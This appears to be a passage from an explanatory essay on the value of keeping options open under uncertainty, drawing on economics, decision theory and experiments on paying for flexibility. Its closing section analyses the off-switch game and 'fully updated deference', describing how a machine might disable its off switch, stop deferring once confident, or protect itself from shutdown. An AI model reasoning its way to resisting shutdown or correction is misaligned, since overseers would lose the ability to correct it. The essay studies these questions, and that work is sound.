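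In this example, greater initial uncertainty also widens the spread of future beliefs if the noise stays the same. When the standard deviation of the project's value doubles from 10 to 20 and the noise remains at 30, the value of the right to decline rises from 1.26 to 4.43. But whatever makes the world less certain may also make observations of it noisier. If the standard deviation doubles from 10 to 20 while the noise rises from 10 to 60, the value of the right to decline falls from 2.82 to 2.52.

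In *Why Firms Reduce Business Risk Revisited*, Rasmusen (2020) separates two kinds of risk that businesses face. "Value risk" is the spread of a project's possible expected profits, and "cash-flow noise" is the variation of its yearly results around the expected profit. He imagines a firm that can sell a brand of soap for up to three years and has an even chance of being well suited to the business.

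- Brand A earns nothing in any year.
- Brand B earns 1 a year if the firm is well suited and loses 1 a year if it is not.
- Brand C has the same expected yearly profits as B, but they vary with the market. It earns 2 in a normal year, which has a probability of 70%. In a difficult year it loses 4/3 if the firm is well suited and 8 if it is not.

All three brands have an expected profit of 0 a year if the firm has to keep selling them. With B, an ill-suited firm finds out after one year and stops, so the expected profit over three years is ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. With C, an ill-suited firm finds out only when a difficult year comes, and there is about one chance in three that none does. Its expected loss is 2.19, so the overall expected profit is about 0.4. The option to stop is therefore most valuable with B, even though C's profits vary the most.

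Good's theorem assumes that information is free, but here the firm has to pay for it by selling soap. In a second model, Rasmusen lets a firm run a project of unknown quality and watch its cash flow. In one numerical example, the firm should continue until the probability that the project is good falls to 2%. If the noise is three times as large, it should stop at 14%, because it would learn too slowly to justify further losses.

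Flexible power is therefore worth most to agents that know little now but expect to know much more by the time they choose. These are not always the agents that know least. An agent may be so ignorant that it will learn nothing relevant before it has to choose, and then it gains nothing by keeping its options open.

### What one more option adds

Suppose the agent will learn the values of its actions before it chooses, or at least will have estimates V₁, V₂ and so on. A wider spread in these values then never reduces the flexibility premium over any single action.

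To prove this, add noise e₁, e₂ and so on to the values, where each noise term averages zero whatever the original values are. For any given set of original values, the argument behind Good's theorem gives

E[max(V₁ + e₁, V₂ + e₂, …)] ≥ max(V₁, V₂, …),

since the agent could always ignore the noise and stick with the action that was best without it. Averaging over the original values shows that the noise cannot make the menu worth less. It leaves the average value of every single action unchanged, so the premium over any of them stays the same or rises.

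However, agents rarely choose between a menu and a single action. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to save money on commuting still has many options, but fewer than before. The premium of a larger menu over a smaller one is the difference between their values. Both values tend to rise with uncertainty, so the premium can rise or fall.

A farmer has one crop that does well in wet summers and another that does well in dry ones. Each summer, the crop that suits the weather is worth x and the other is worth −x, and the farmer knows before planting whether the summer will be wet or dry. A third crop is worth 1 in any weather.

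| x | Best of the two weather-dependent crops | Best of all three | Added by the third crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each weather-dependent crop averages 0 throughout, so the third column also shows how much more the full menu is worth than a commitment to one of those crops. This premium never falls as the stakes rise, which is consistent with the proof. But the reliable third crop adds less and less, because the farmer already has a good crop for every summer and needs the reliable one only when the others are worth little.

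The result changes if both risky crops do well in the same weather, so that they are either both worth x or both worth −x. The farmer with only those two then averages 0, whatever x is. The third crop adds 1 at x = 0.2 and x = 0.9, and 1.25 at x = 1.5, so it is now worth more when the spread is wide. Each risky crop considered alone is the same as before, so the difference comes from how their values move relative to each other and to the third.

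The same is true of the right to swap one risky asset for another. Margrabe, in *The Value of an Option to Exchange One Asset for Another*, a paper from 1978, derived a formula for its value and noted that it is at once a call on the asset received and a put on the asset given up. If the assets are worth A and B, the holder gains max(A − B, 0). In the log-normal model, the volatility that enters the formula is that of the relative price A/B. If the two assets have volatilities σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ, its square is

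σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

For two assets that both cost 100 today and have a volatility of 20%, the right to exchange one for the other in a year is worth 15.85 if they move in exactly opposite directions, 11.25 if they are uncorrelated, 7.97 if their correlation is 0.5, and nothing if they always move together.

More volatility in one asset can even make the option worthless. Suppose A has a volatility of 20% and B of 40%, with a correlation of 1. The relative price then has a volatility of 20%, and the right to exchange is worth 7.97. If A's volatility rises to 40%, the two assets will always have the same price, so the right is worth nothing. This is consistent with the proof above, which does not cover extra movement in A that is predictable from the price of B.

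For an agent, uncertainty that affects all actions equally therefore drops out. If a recession would take the same amount C from the nurse's utility in either city, then

max(V − C, K − C) = max(V, K) − C,

and the recession is no reason to keep her menu open. An agent can be very uncertain about how good its future will be and still have little use for flexibility, as long as it knows which of its actions will turn out best.

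### When more uncertainty makes information worth less

The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning something minus the expected utility of choosing now. If the information is perfect, this is the flexibility premium over the best single action. It need not rise with uncertainty, as the economist J. P. Gould showed with a counterexample published in 1974.

*Uncertainty and the Value of Information* (Plummer, 1985) reviews Gould's result and gives a new example in which greater uncertainty makes information less valuable. A firm buys an input whose productivity depends on an unknown quantity a, which may be 0.1, 1 or 1.9. The input is fully productive at a = 1 but only 19% as productive at either extreme. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, learning a before buying the input is worth 11.51. If the probabilities change to 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45, the average of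 a is still 1 and its spread is wider, but the information is worth only 6.98.

The proof in the previous subsection concerned the spread of the values of actions, but here the spread is in a. Both extremes of a are equally bad for the firm, so moving probability towards them makes the firm more confident that productivity will be low. Average productivity drops from 35% to 27% of the maximum, and its variance drops too. Gould proved that the reversal cannot happen if the payoff of every action is a linear function of the unknown quantity. A wider spread of that quantity then also widens the spread of the values, so the earlier proof applies. Oi's firm meets this condition because its profit at any fixed output is linear in the price.

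Medical tests are a more familiar case. In *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests*, Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues (2020) study a treatment that improves a sick patient's health by b and harms a healthy patient's by c. Without a test, a risk-neutral patient should accept treatment if the probability p of disease is above c/(b + c). Below this threshold, a perfect test is worth pb, because it finds the sick patients who would otherwise go untreated. Above it, the test is worth (1 − p)c, because it spares healthy patients the treatment.

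If b is 10 and c is 2, the threshold is 1/6 and the test is worth most there, about 1.67. At p = ½ the patient is far more uncertain about having the disease, but the test is worth only 1. With even odds of a disease that treatment helps so much, the patient should accept treatment anyway, and the test can only prevent a small harm. (Raising p also changes the average value of treatment, so this is not a mean-preserving spread.)

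At the threshold, the patient is most uncertain about which decision to take. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows that, under quite general conditions, information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the alternatives beforehand, and less the more strongly they prefer one. The same is true of the project with a standard deviation of 10. If its mean is 0, the agent is indifferent between taking and declining it, and perfect information is worth 3.99. If its mean is 10, perfect information is worth only 0.83, because the agent would take the project anyway and usually be right.

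Better information and greater uncertainty therefore have different effects. A more precise signal can never be worth less to an agent who gets it free. Hilton (1981) generalizes the contrast in *The Determinants of Information Value*, showing that some attributes of an information system affect its value in a consistent direction, whereas attributes of the decision and the decision maker do not.

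### Acting before the answer arrives

The agents discussed so far could wait for their information before acting. Margrabe proved that the holder of an option to exchange two assets also does best to wait until the last possible moment to use it. But an agent usually has to act in the meantime, and its actions may limit or expand the choices it has later.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, studied how the first of two decisions depends on how much the agent will learn before the second. In his model, the agent acts, receives a signal about the state of the world, acts again and finally learns the true state. Epstein says uncertainty resolves earlier when the signal is more informative and the agent's initial beliefs are unchanged.

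The result is clear if one of the first actions is totally irreversible, meaning that it also fixes the second action. A better signal does not change the expected value of taking that action, because the agent cannot use the signal afterwards. It can raise the value of keeping both actions open, but cannot lower it. An agent that would wait for a poor signal will therefore also wait for a better one. This is the same comparison between a menu and a single action, except that the information gets better instead of the spread getting wider.

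Epstein found equally clear results for some partial commitments. In one example, a planner can pave over farmland for highways now or later but cannot turn a highway back into a farm. If the benefits of the two periods add up, the planner paves less now when better information will arrive later. Similarly, a producer who can order equipment early at a low price or later at a higher one orders less early when better information is coming.

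Saving is a more complicated case. Suppose a person divides her wealth between consumption in three periods. Her savings earn a known return from the first period to the second and an uncertain one from the second to the third. If she will learn the uncertain return before the second period, she has a reason to save more in the first, because money she spends then cannot be recovered. But the information also makes her better off in the future, which is a reason to spend more now.

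Epstein showed that the balance depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. Better information makes her save more if her relative risk aversion is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1. The table applies his model to someone with a wealth of 100 who does not discount the future. Her first-period savings keep their value, and each unit she saves in the second period becomes 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability.

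| Uncertain return | First-period savings, risk aversion ½ | First-period savings, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a certain return of 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Learned only in the third period | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Learned before the second-period choice | 66.3 | 68.1 |

The person with a risk aversion of 2 saves more because the return is uncertain, and a little less if she will learn it early. Both effects are reversed for the person with a risk aversion of ½. Both people are better off learning the return early. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the tendency to keep options open for future information holds more widely than economists generally recognize, but agrees that it fails for people who are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In Epstein's model, those are the people with high relative risk aversion.

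In the table, learning earlier has an effect in the same direction as starting with less uncertainty. In Epstein's other main example, a firm orders capital before it hires labour. If the firm will learn its selling price before hiring, earlier learning instead affects its demand for capital in the same direction as greater initial uncertainty. If it will learn nothing before hiring, greater uncertainty about the price has no effect, because only the expected price matters to it. Epstein concluded that there is no general relationship between how greater prior uncertainty and earlier resolution affect agents' initial decisions.

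Salanié and Treich found that such ambiguity is normal. For most payoff functions, whether better information raises or lowers the first decision depends on the details of the agent's beliefs and signals. Many of the clear results in the literature rely on an absolute barrier, such as a ban on replanting a forest. If the agent can instead reverse its decision at a cost that rises smoothly, the direction of the effect can depend on how the curvature of that cost changes.

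This creates a problem for defining flexibility. According to Salanié and Treich, Jones and Ostroy suggested calling a decision more flexible if the prospect of better information favours it, because an agent who will know more wants more choices available. Their main example was an investor who holds money while waiting for news about other assets. Salanié and Treich show that if the cost of trading depends only on the amount traded, the investor's reason to hold money comes from limits on how much of each asset they can own, not from the news. They also argue that better information often favours decisions that make later mistakes more harmful, since a well-informed agent will make fewer of them.

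Oi's firm can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that it does not yet own a plant, that building one costs 55 and is irreversible, and that the price will be 5 or 15 with equal probability. If the firm must choose its output before it learns the price, the plant will earn 50 on average and is not worth building. If it will learn the price after building but before choosing its output, the plant will earn 62.5 on average, so the prospect of information leads the firm to make an irreversible investment. The plant uses up the firm's money, but it also lets the firm choose among outputs that it could not produce before. The firm would do better still if it could learn the price before building. It would then build only at a price of 15, for an average gain of ½ × (112.5 − 55) = 28.75, compared with 7.5 from building at once.

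## Uncertainty about one's own future goals

The woman with her savings in the bank may not know whether she will want a house near her parents or a flat in the capital. The economist Tjalling Koopmans addressed this kind of uncertainty in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1964). People who plan ahead often choose a set of opportunities first and choose among them later. Koopmans proposed that economists study how people rank such sets, and Kreps did so in his 1979 paper.

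Kreps's example is a diner who picks a menu now and a dish later. She can rank all menus consistently, and her ranking satisfies two axioms:

1. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
2. If adding a dish to a menu does not improve it, adding that dish to a longer version of the menu does not improve it either.

The second axiom makes sense because the diner will eat only one dish. If she never wants chicken when she could have steak, she will not want it when she could have steak or fish. The axiom would fail for things people use together. A left glove adds nothing to a drawer of scarves, but it adds much more if the drawer also holds the right glove.

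Kreps proved that anyone whose ranking satisfies both axioms chooses menus as if she valued a menu M at

V(M) = Σₛ p(s) × max u(b, s),

where the maximum is over the dishes b in M. Here s stands for a taste, meaning a goal that she may have at dinner, p(s) for its probability, and u(b, s) for the utility of dish b to someone with that taste.

In his example, the diner has a 90% chance of wanting steak and a 10% chance of wanting chicken. The dish she wants will be worth 1 to her, and the other will be worth 0. A menu with only steak is worth 0.9 and a menu with only chicken is worth 0.1. A menu with both is worth 1, so the flexibility premium over steak alone is 0.1.

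Uncertainty appears in the formula but in neither axiom. A diner who knew her taste would value a menu only as much as its best dish, so a menu with two dishes would never be worth more to her than one with just the better dish. Kreps therefore interpreted a strict preference for a menu with both dishes as a sign that she does not know what she will want.

### Why a wider spread of goals adds value

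A goal can be written as a list of utilities, u₁ to u_K, one for each possible outcome. An action that leads to outcome i with probability βᵢ has an expected utility of β₁u₁ + … + β_K u_K, which is linear in the goal. An agent that knows its goal when it chooses from a menu of actions gets the highest of these expected utilities. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini build their proofs on this maximum in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001). A maximum of linear functions is convex, as with Oi's firm, so the value of a menu is convex in the goal and Jensen's inequality applies.

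Suppose having a garden has a weight of w in the woman's future goal, so the house will be worth 100w to her and the flat 100(1 − w).

| Possible weights on a garden, with equal chances | House alone | Flat alone | Both available | Flexibility premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 0 or 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The average weight is 0.5 in every row, so neither commitment gains or loses value. The menu gains value because she will pick the house if she turns out to want a garden and the flat if she does not.

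The earlier proof about noise in the values of actions also applies to noise in the goal. A wider spread of possible goals therefore never lowers the premium of a menu over a single action. The premium over a smaller menu can still fall, as it did with the farmer's third crop.

A wider spread of possible goals does not always raise option value. Suppose the woman is equally likely to end up caring twice as much about housing as she expects or not caring at all. Every utility, and therefore the value of every menu, is then multiplied by 2 or by 0, which leaves the averages unchanged. She would still choose the same home if she cared twice as much, whereas the gain in the table comes from possible goals that favour different homes.

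### Knowing the goal in time, and accepting it

Kreps's formula assumes the agent knows its goal before it chooses. If the woman has to buy a home before she finds out what she wants, she can only choose based on her average goal, so having both homes available is worth 50 in every row.

Partial knowledge of her future goals raises the premium less than full knowledge would. Suppose she will end up caring only about a garden or only about city life, and a year of renting will leave her 70% sure which. When she buys, one home will have an expected utility of 70 and the other 30, so her premium is 20, as in the middle row.

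Some questions about goals may stay open for much longer than a question about housing. A person who is unsure whether an animal's suffering matters as much as a human's may read moral philosophy for five years and be no surer. Like uncertainty about the world, her uncertainty is a reason to keep her options open only if something she reads could change her mind. Bostrom's argument for preserving humanity's options while its ultimate aims are unclear likewise depends on how much humanity can expect to learn about those aims.

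The formula also assumes that the present agent accepts the later goal as the right standard, because it values a menu by the utility that the later taste assigns to the chosen item. This assumption is reasonable for a learned goal, such as the woman's discovery that gardening makes her happy. But if she expects advertising to give her an expensive taste that she now rejects, she may prefer a smaller menu. Dekel and colleagues allow for this in a more general formula that counts satisfying some tastes as a loss.

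### Goals have no common unit

A share's price is in dollars whether it rises or falls, but Kreps's formula adds up utilities from different tastes, and the diner's choices between menus do not show how a unit of one compares with a unit of another. Kreps noted that the probabilities in his formula therefore have no independent meaning. As Ahn and Sarver (2013) explain in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, a taste can matter to the choice of menu because it is likely or because it is strong, and the choice looks the same either way.

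In the table, the strength of a taste is the utility of the preferred dish minus the utility of the other dish, which is 0.

| | 90/10 reading | 50/50 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for steak | 90% chance, strength 1 | 50% chance, strength 1.8 |
| Taste for chicken | 10% chance, strength 1 | 50% chance, strength 0.2 |
| Value of steak alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value of chicken alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value of both | 1 | 1 |
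| Standard deviation of chicken's advantage over steak | 0.6 | 1.0 |

These two diners would make the same choice between any menus of steak and chicken, and both would give up at most 0.1 to keep chicken on the menu. Yet one diner's goals are two-thirds more volatile than the other's if we measure volatility by the standard deviation of chicken's advantage over steak, as we would for the right to swap one asset for another.

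Jensen's inequality holds on both readings, but it is harder to apply to goals. An agent's goals can become more spread out around the same average only if there is a scale on which to average them. The market supplies that scale for share prices, but for goals it has to come from some further fact about the agent or from a convention.

### What could supply a unit

Under Kreps's formula, a person's preferences among menus don't determine even the list of her possible tastes. Dekel and colleagues show this with someone who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. In a version with steak, chicken and fish, she might have three equally likely tastes, each of which values one dish at 1 and the others at 0. Or she might have three tastes that each rank all the dishes, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0: steak over chicken over fish, chicken over fish over steak, and fish over steak over chicken.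 Both lists make every longer menu better than every shorter one.

Dekel and colleagues allowed menus to contain lotteries and proved that choices between such menus identify a single set of possible tastes, provided that each taste ranks lotteries by expected utility. Suppose a menu offers steak or a coin toss between chicken and fish, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between steak and fish. If each taste values only one dish, the addition is worthless. But someone who values fish at 2, steak at 1 and chicken at 0 expects 1 from either of the original items and 1.5 from the new one, so she benefits from the addition.

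This allows a limited comparison between people. If Ann wants extra flexibility wherever Bea does, Ann's set of possible tastes contains all of Bea's. But the comparison ignores how likely each taste is. A taste with a 1% probability counts as much as one with a 50% probability, whereas volatility depends on the probabilities.

To recover the probabilities, Dekel and colleagues suggest adding something that the agent values equally under every taste, such as money. Suppose the restaurant offers a rebate of r on the steak, measured in the same units as utility. If the diner turns out to want chicken, she will order it only if her taste for it is stronger than r. Having chicken on the menu as well as the discounted steak is therefore worth

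- 0.1 × max(1 − r, 0) on the 90/10 reading, and
- 0.5 × max(0.2 − r, 0) on the 50/50 reading.

Without a rebate, both premiums equal 0.1. With a rebate of 0.1 they are 0.09 and 0.05, and with a rebate of 0.5 they are 0.05 and 0. Each premium is the expected payoff of a call option on the strength of the diner's taste for chicken, with the rebate as the strike. If her premium shrinks quickly as the rebate grows, she will probably want chicken, but only slightly. The method works only if money is worth the same to the diner whatever her tastes turn out to be, which someone who may one day take a vow of poverty cannot assume.

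*Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) uses public events instead of money. For example, a retailer signs a supply contract today. Tomorrow only she will know whether demand for her goods is high or low, but everyone will see an index of consumer confidence. The contract can therefore offer her one menu of quantities if confidence is high and another if it is low.

Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely, and the retailer is indifferent between a one-percentage-point increase in the chance that a large delivery is available when confidence is high and a two-point increase when it is low. She would use the large delivery only if demand were high, and she would then want it equally strongly in both cases. High demand must therefore be twice as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. If a similar trade over small deliveries implies that low demand is half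 as likely when confidence is high, the chance of high demand must be 2/3 when confidence is high and 1/3 when it is low.

The method fails if confidence gives her no information about demand. More generally, Sadowski proved that the observable events must shift the agent's beliefs in as many independent ways as there are possible tastes. The method also assumes that these events change only the probabilities of the tastes, not their strengths. Sadowski showed that this assumption does not restrict the retailer's choices between contracts, so it cannot be tested from those choices.

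Ahn and Sarver add observations of what people choose from their menus. If the diner orders chicken on one evening in ten, the 90/10 reading is correct. If she orders it every other evening, her taste for it must be likely but weak. They proved that the combined data determine both the probabilities and the relative strengths of her tastes under two conditions. If adding an item makes a menu better, the agent must sometimes choose it, and if the agent sometimes chooses an item for a reason other than breaking a tie, adding it must make the menu better. A diner who sees no value in having chicken on the menu but sometimes orders it violates the second condition, and Ahn and Sarver interpret this as a failure to foresee one of her own tastes.

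Frequencies are easy to collect for choices of dinner, but the woman with her savings will probably buy a home only a few times, and humanity will settle its ultimate aims once if at all. For such rare choices, we have to rely on the agent's stated probabilities or on a common measure such as money.

The parallel with volatility becomes exact when there is a unit for measuring the strength of tastes. In *Dynamic preference for flexibility*, Sadowski and Krishna (2014) model a person who repeatedly chooses how much to consume and save while her tastes fluctuate. Her willingness to trade satisfaction today for satisfaction later identifies both the probabilities of her possible tastes and their strengths. They found that one person has a greater preference for flexibility than another when her beliefs about her tastes are a "dilation" of the other's, which is a mean-preserving spread in several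 dimensions. An earlier working paper with the same title (Krishna and Sadowski, 2010) gives an example of an economy with a representative investor, where a greater preference for flexibility goes with more volatile asset prices.

### Giving every goal the same variance

Philosophers face this lack of a common unit when they ask how to act under moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral theory is true. One theory may count pleasures and another may count broken promises, with no exchange rate between them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed a convention of multiplying each theory's values by a factor that gives all the theories the same variance across the available options. Every theory then has equal weight before its probability is taken into account.

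Ahn and Sarver, and separately Sadowski, use similar arithmetic for a different purpose. They label each taste with a list of utilities that sum to 0 and whose squares sum to 1, so all the labels have the same variance. Sadowski then multiplies each label by an "intensity", so a taste can still be strong or weak. Under the philosophers' convention, all goals would have the same intensity.

Such a convention would remove much of what makes goals volatile. In the table of homes, a garden weight of 0.7 makes the house worth 40 more than the flat, and a weight of 1 makes it worth 100 more. Normalisation makes these two goals identical, so the second and third rows describe the same uncertainty and have the same premium. In the first row, the certain weight of 0.5 makes her indifferent, so there is no variance to normalise.

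The convention can also change the premium greatly. On the 50/50 reading, it reduces the diner's taste for steak from 1.8 to 1 and raises her taste for chicken from 0.2 to 1. The menu with both dishes is still worth 1, but steak alone falls to 0.5, so the premium rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If money or observed choices had already shown that her taste for chicken was weak, the convention would override that evidence. The convention is easier to defend for moral theories, where such evidence may not exist.

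Normalisation also changes the source of the premium. With three or more outcomes, we can picture a goal as an arrow whose direction represents what the goal favours and whose length represents its strength. Normalised goals are arrows of equal length, and the average of two that point in different directions is always shorter than either. Jensen's inequality requires comparing a goal held with certainty to a spread of goals with the same average, but different normalised goals can never average to a normalised goal.

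Suppose the woman can also buy a terraced house in a suburb, and her utilities are normalised to a variance of 1. If she is sure to want the suburb and is indifferent between the other two homes, the menu and a commitment to the suburb are both worth 1.41. Now suppose she is equally likely to rank the garden first and the flat last or the reverse, with the suburb halfway between. The menu is then worth 1.22 and every commitment 0. Her premium has risen from 0 to 1.22, although the menu is worth less. Flexibility becomes more valuable here because the commitments get worse, whereas an option on a more volatile share gains value while the share's average price stays the same.

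The result also depends on which options the variance covers. Adding oysters to the 90/10 diner's menu can change which dish she should pick, even if she would never order them. If she would value oysters at −10 when she wants steak and at 0 when she wants chicken, the variance in the steak case becomes so large that normalisation shrinks her taste for steak to about a tenth of the strength of her taste for chicken. Steak's expected advantage from the 90% case is then 0.18, and chicken's from the 10% case is 0.21, so she should now pick chicken if she had to commit to one dish.

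### Pessimism about future tastes

Kreps's formula averages over tastes, but people can prefer larger menus without averaging. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, proved that every utility function that never ranks a menu below a smaller one it contains can be written as the valuation of an extreme pessimist who is unsure of her future tastes. For each taste she might have, she works out the utility of the best item on the menu, and she values the menu at the lowest of these utilities.

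The result needs only Kreps's first axiom. His second axiom can fail for a pessimist who may want either steak or chicken and does not care for fish. Adding chicken to a menu of fish does not help her, because she may want steak, but adding it to a menu of fish and steak does, because it covers the only remaining bad case. But if a person's choices satisfy both axioms, her preference for larger menus is equally consistent with averaging and pessimism.

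The difference matters because a wider spread of goals can reduce a pessimist's premium. Suppose the woman will want only the house or only the flat, and the one she wants will be worth 100 to her and the other 0. In the worst case, having both available is worth 100 and having only the house is worth 0, so her premium for having both is 100. Now suppose instead that if she doesn't want the house, the flat is equally likely to be worth 200 or 0 to her. Its average value is still 100, but in the worst case she will care about neither home, so her premium falls to 0. Someone who averages over her goals has a premium of 50 in both cases.

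### Experiments on paying for flexibility

Dean and McNeill (2014) tested Ahn and Sarver's conditions experimentally in a paper also titled *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*. Their subjects, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a website where people do small tasks for pay), added pairs of three-digit numbers under three contracts. "Low" paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums, "High" paid $0.40 for 50, and "Flex" let the worker choose either target while working. Workers could also stop early and earn nothing.

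Participants first worked for up to 15 minutes under each contract, in random order. They then made a series of choices between two contracts, with a small payment attached to one or the other. The experimenters picked one of these choices at random and carried it out in a final session. A participant who gave up at least a cent to get one contract over another counted as strictly preferring the first. Of the 239 participants, 124 passed checks for careless answers.

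Among those 124, 35% strictly preferred Flex to both Low and High, compared with the 17% expected if they had picked at random among all consistent rankings. When Dean and McNeill also varied the lower target between 5 and 20 sums, 48% showed such a preference at least once. Only 6% preferred a smaller menu.

Workers who paid for an option were also more likely to use it. Of those who had paid for Flex over High, 37% did 20 sums when working under Flex, compared with 9% of the others. Of those who had paid for Flex over Low, 77% did 50 sums, compared with 42% of the others. These differences could arise without goal uncertainty, since a worker who always prefers 20 sums will pay for Flex over High and then do 20. The 43 workers who preferred Flex to both alternatives are stronger evidence of goal uncertainty, because a worker who already knew their taste would gain nothing from Flex over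 the better alternative. Under Flex, 12 of them did 20 sums, 28 did 50 and 3 did neither.

Dean and McNeill argue that these workers were unsure how they would weigh effort against money, not whether they could finish in time. Workers used most of the time limit without reaching 50 in only 5% of the relevant sessions. Of the workers who had ever been too slow to reach 50, 17% preferred flexibility, compared with 39% of the rest.

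A second treatment added uncertainty directly. The higher target was either 30 sums or 70, and under a "random" contract a fair draw decided between them after the worker chose the contract but before work began. Of 61 careful participants, 41% preferred flexibility with the random target, compared with 23% when the target was certain to be 30 and 16% when it was certain to be 70. This is good evidence that uncertainty makes people value flexibility, but the draw only made the difficulty of the job uncertain and did not make the workers' goals less predictable.

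The experiment does not show that people whose choices vary more also pay more for flexibility. Each worker faced each assigned contract only once, so Dean and McNeill had to pool workers with similar preferences and measure variation across the group. A direct test would require observing the same person under the same contract many times and comparing the variation in her effort with the price she would pay for Flex.

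Even then, variation in her choices might not reflect changing tastes. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) told people they would be asked the same questions several times in a row, and a large majority still changed some answers. Their tastes are unlikely to have changed that quickly. Adeney (2026) studied why people often choose a mixture of two lotteries over either one, and found that fewer than 15% of observations fitted a real preference for mixing, while about 75% fitted choices with a random element. If some of that randomness is error, Ahn and Sarver's method would treat mistakes as tastes and assign probabilities to goals the person never has.

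## A machine unsure of what its user wants

The woman with her savings keeps her options open because she herself will find out what she wants. When a machine works for someone else, that person may already know what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies when such a machine has a reason to leave its own off switch alone. As co-author Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable the switch.

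The machine in their game aims to maximize a person's utility, but it does not know how much utility, U, a certain action would give her. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

### Deferring as a call option

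A rational person who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and switch the machine off if it is negative. Deferring to her therefore yields max(U, 0), the payoff of a call option on U with a strike of 0. A machine that decides alone can expect only the greater of E[U] and 0, so the gain from deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

By Jensen's inequality, the expected gain from letting the person decide is never negative. It is positive whenever the machine thinks that U, the action's value to the person, could be positive or negative, even if it is almost sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to Good's theorem, since the person's decision reveals the sign of U.

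The game satisfies all four conditions that make a call gain from volatility. The payoff is convex, the person knows U before she chooses, her utility is the machine's standard, and the off switch limits the loss to 0. The lack of a common unit for different goals is not a problem here, because U is always measured in units of her utility. The machine's uncertainty about its goal therefore works exactly as volatility does for a call.

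Suppose that the machine's belief about U is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. By the earlier formula for a call on a normally distributed price, deferring is worth m N(m/s) + s n(m/s). If m is positive, the machine would otherwise act and get m. Subtracting m leaves s n(m/s) − m N(−m/s), because 1 − N(m/s) = N(−m/s). If m is negative, the machine would otherwise switch itself off and get 0, so there is nothing to subtract. In both cases the gain from deferring is

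s n(m/s) − |m| N(−|m|/s).

With a mean of 10, the gain is about 0.04 at a standard deviation of 5, 0.83 at 10 and 7.6 at 30. The gain shrinks as the mean moves away from zero, as does the value of information about a project.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's in which Rob, a personal assistant program, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve with 60% probability, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. With a wider range of −90 to 110, booking is still worth 10, but asking is worth 0.55 × 55 = 30.25.

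Waiting helps only if the person's decision is connected to U. If, for example, a lightning strike might switch the machine off, and the action goes ahead with probability p whatever U is, waiting is worth pm, which is never more than the greater of m and 0. Only the average goal then matters, as it does for the woman if she has to buy a home too soon.

### Who should hold the option

Rob's uncertainty makes flexibility more valuable, but the flexibility belongs to Alice. A machine in Rob's position does better by preserving her power to stop it than by gaining the power to ignore her. Uncertainty about a goal is a reason to leave the choice open for whoever will know most about the goal when the choice is made. For the woman with her savings, that person is her later self, but for Rob it is Alice, so goal uncertainty is not always a reason for an agent to seek power for itself.

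The same reasoning favours the machine keeping control if it can find out U in some other way. If Rob could work out exactly how much Alice would enjoy the hotel from her past reviews, it could book only when U is positive. That is worth 18, the same as asking, so if asking had even a slight drawback, Rob would do better not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and they note that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

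### When the machine has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued this point under the name "fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates it with a machine that has wrongly concluded that people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. The machine does not know the colour, so its makers argue that it should let them shut it down. Instead it asks them for the colour and, when they say red, makes red paperclips.

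In the formula, s falls to zero as the machine learns, and the gain from deferring falls with it. Yudkowsky adds that the machine will stop deferring even if it still has doubts, once it expects that no further evidence will resolve them. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself now.

Deferring less does no harm if the machine has learned the right goal. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders. They proved that if she sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model of her does better by acting on its best estimate of her preferences than by always obeying. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

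A machine that is confident in the wrong goal is dangerous because the formula calculates the gain from deferring using the machine's own beliefs. The calculated gain is therefore small, however much the person would benefit from correcting the machine.

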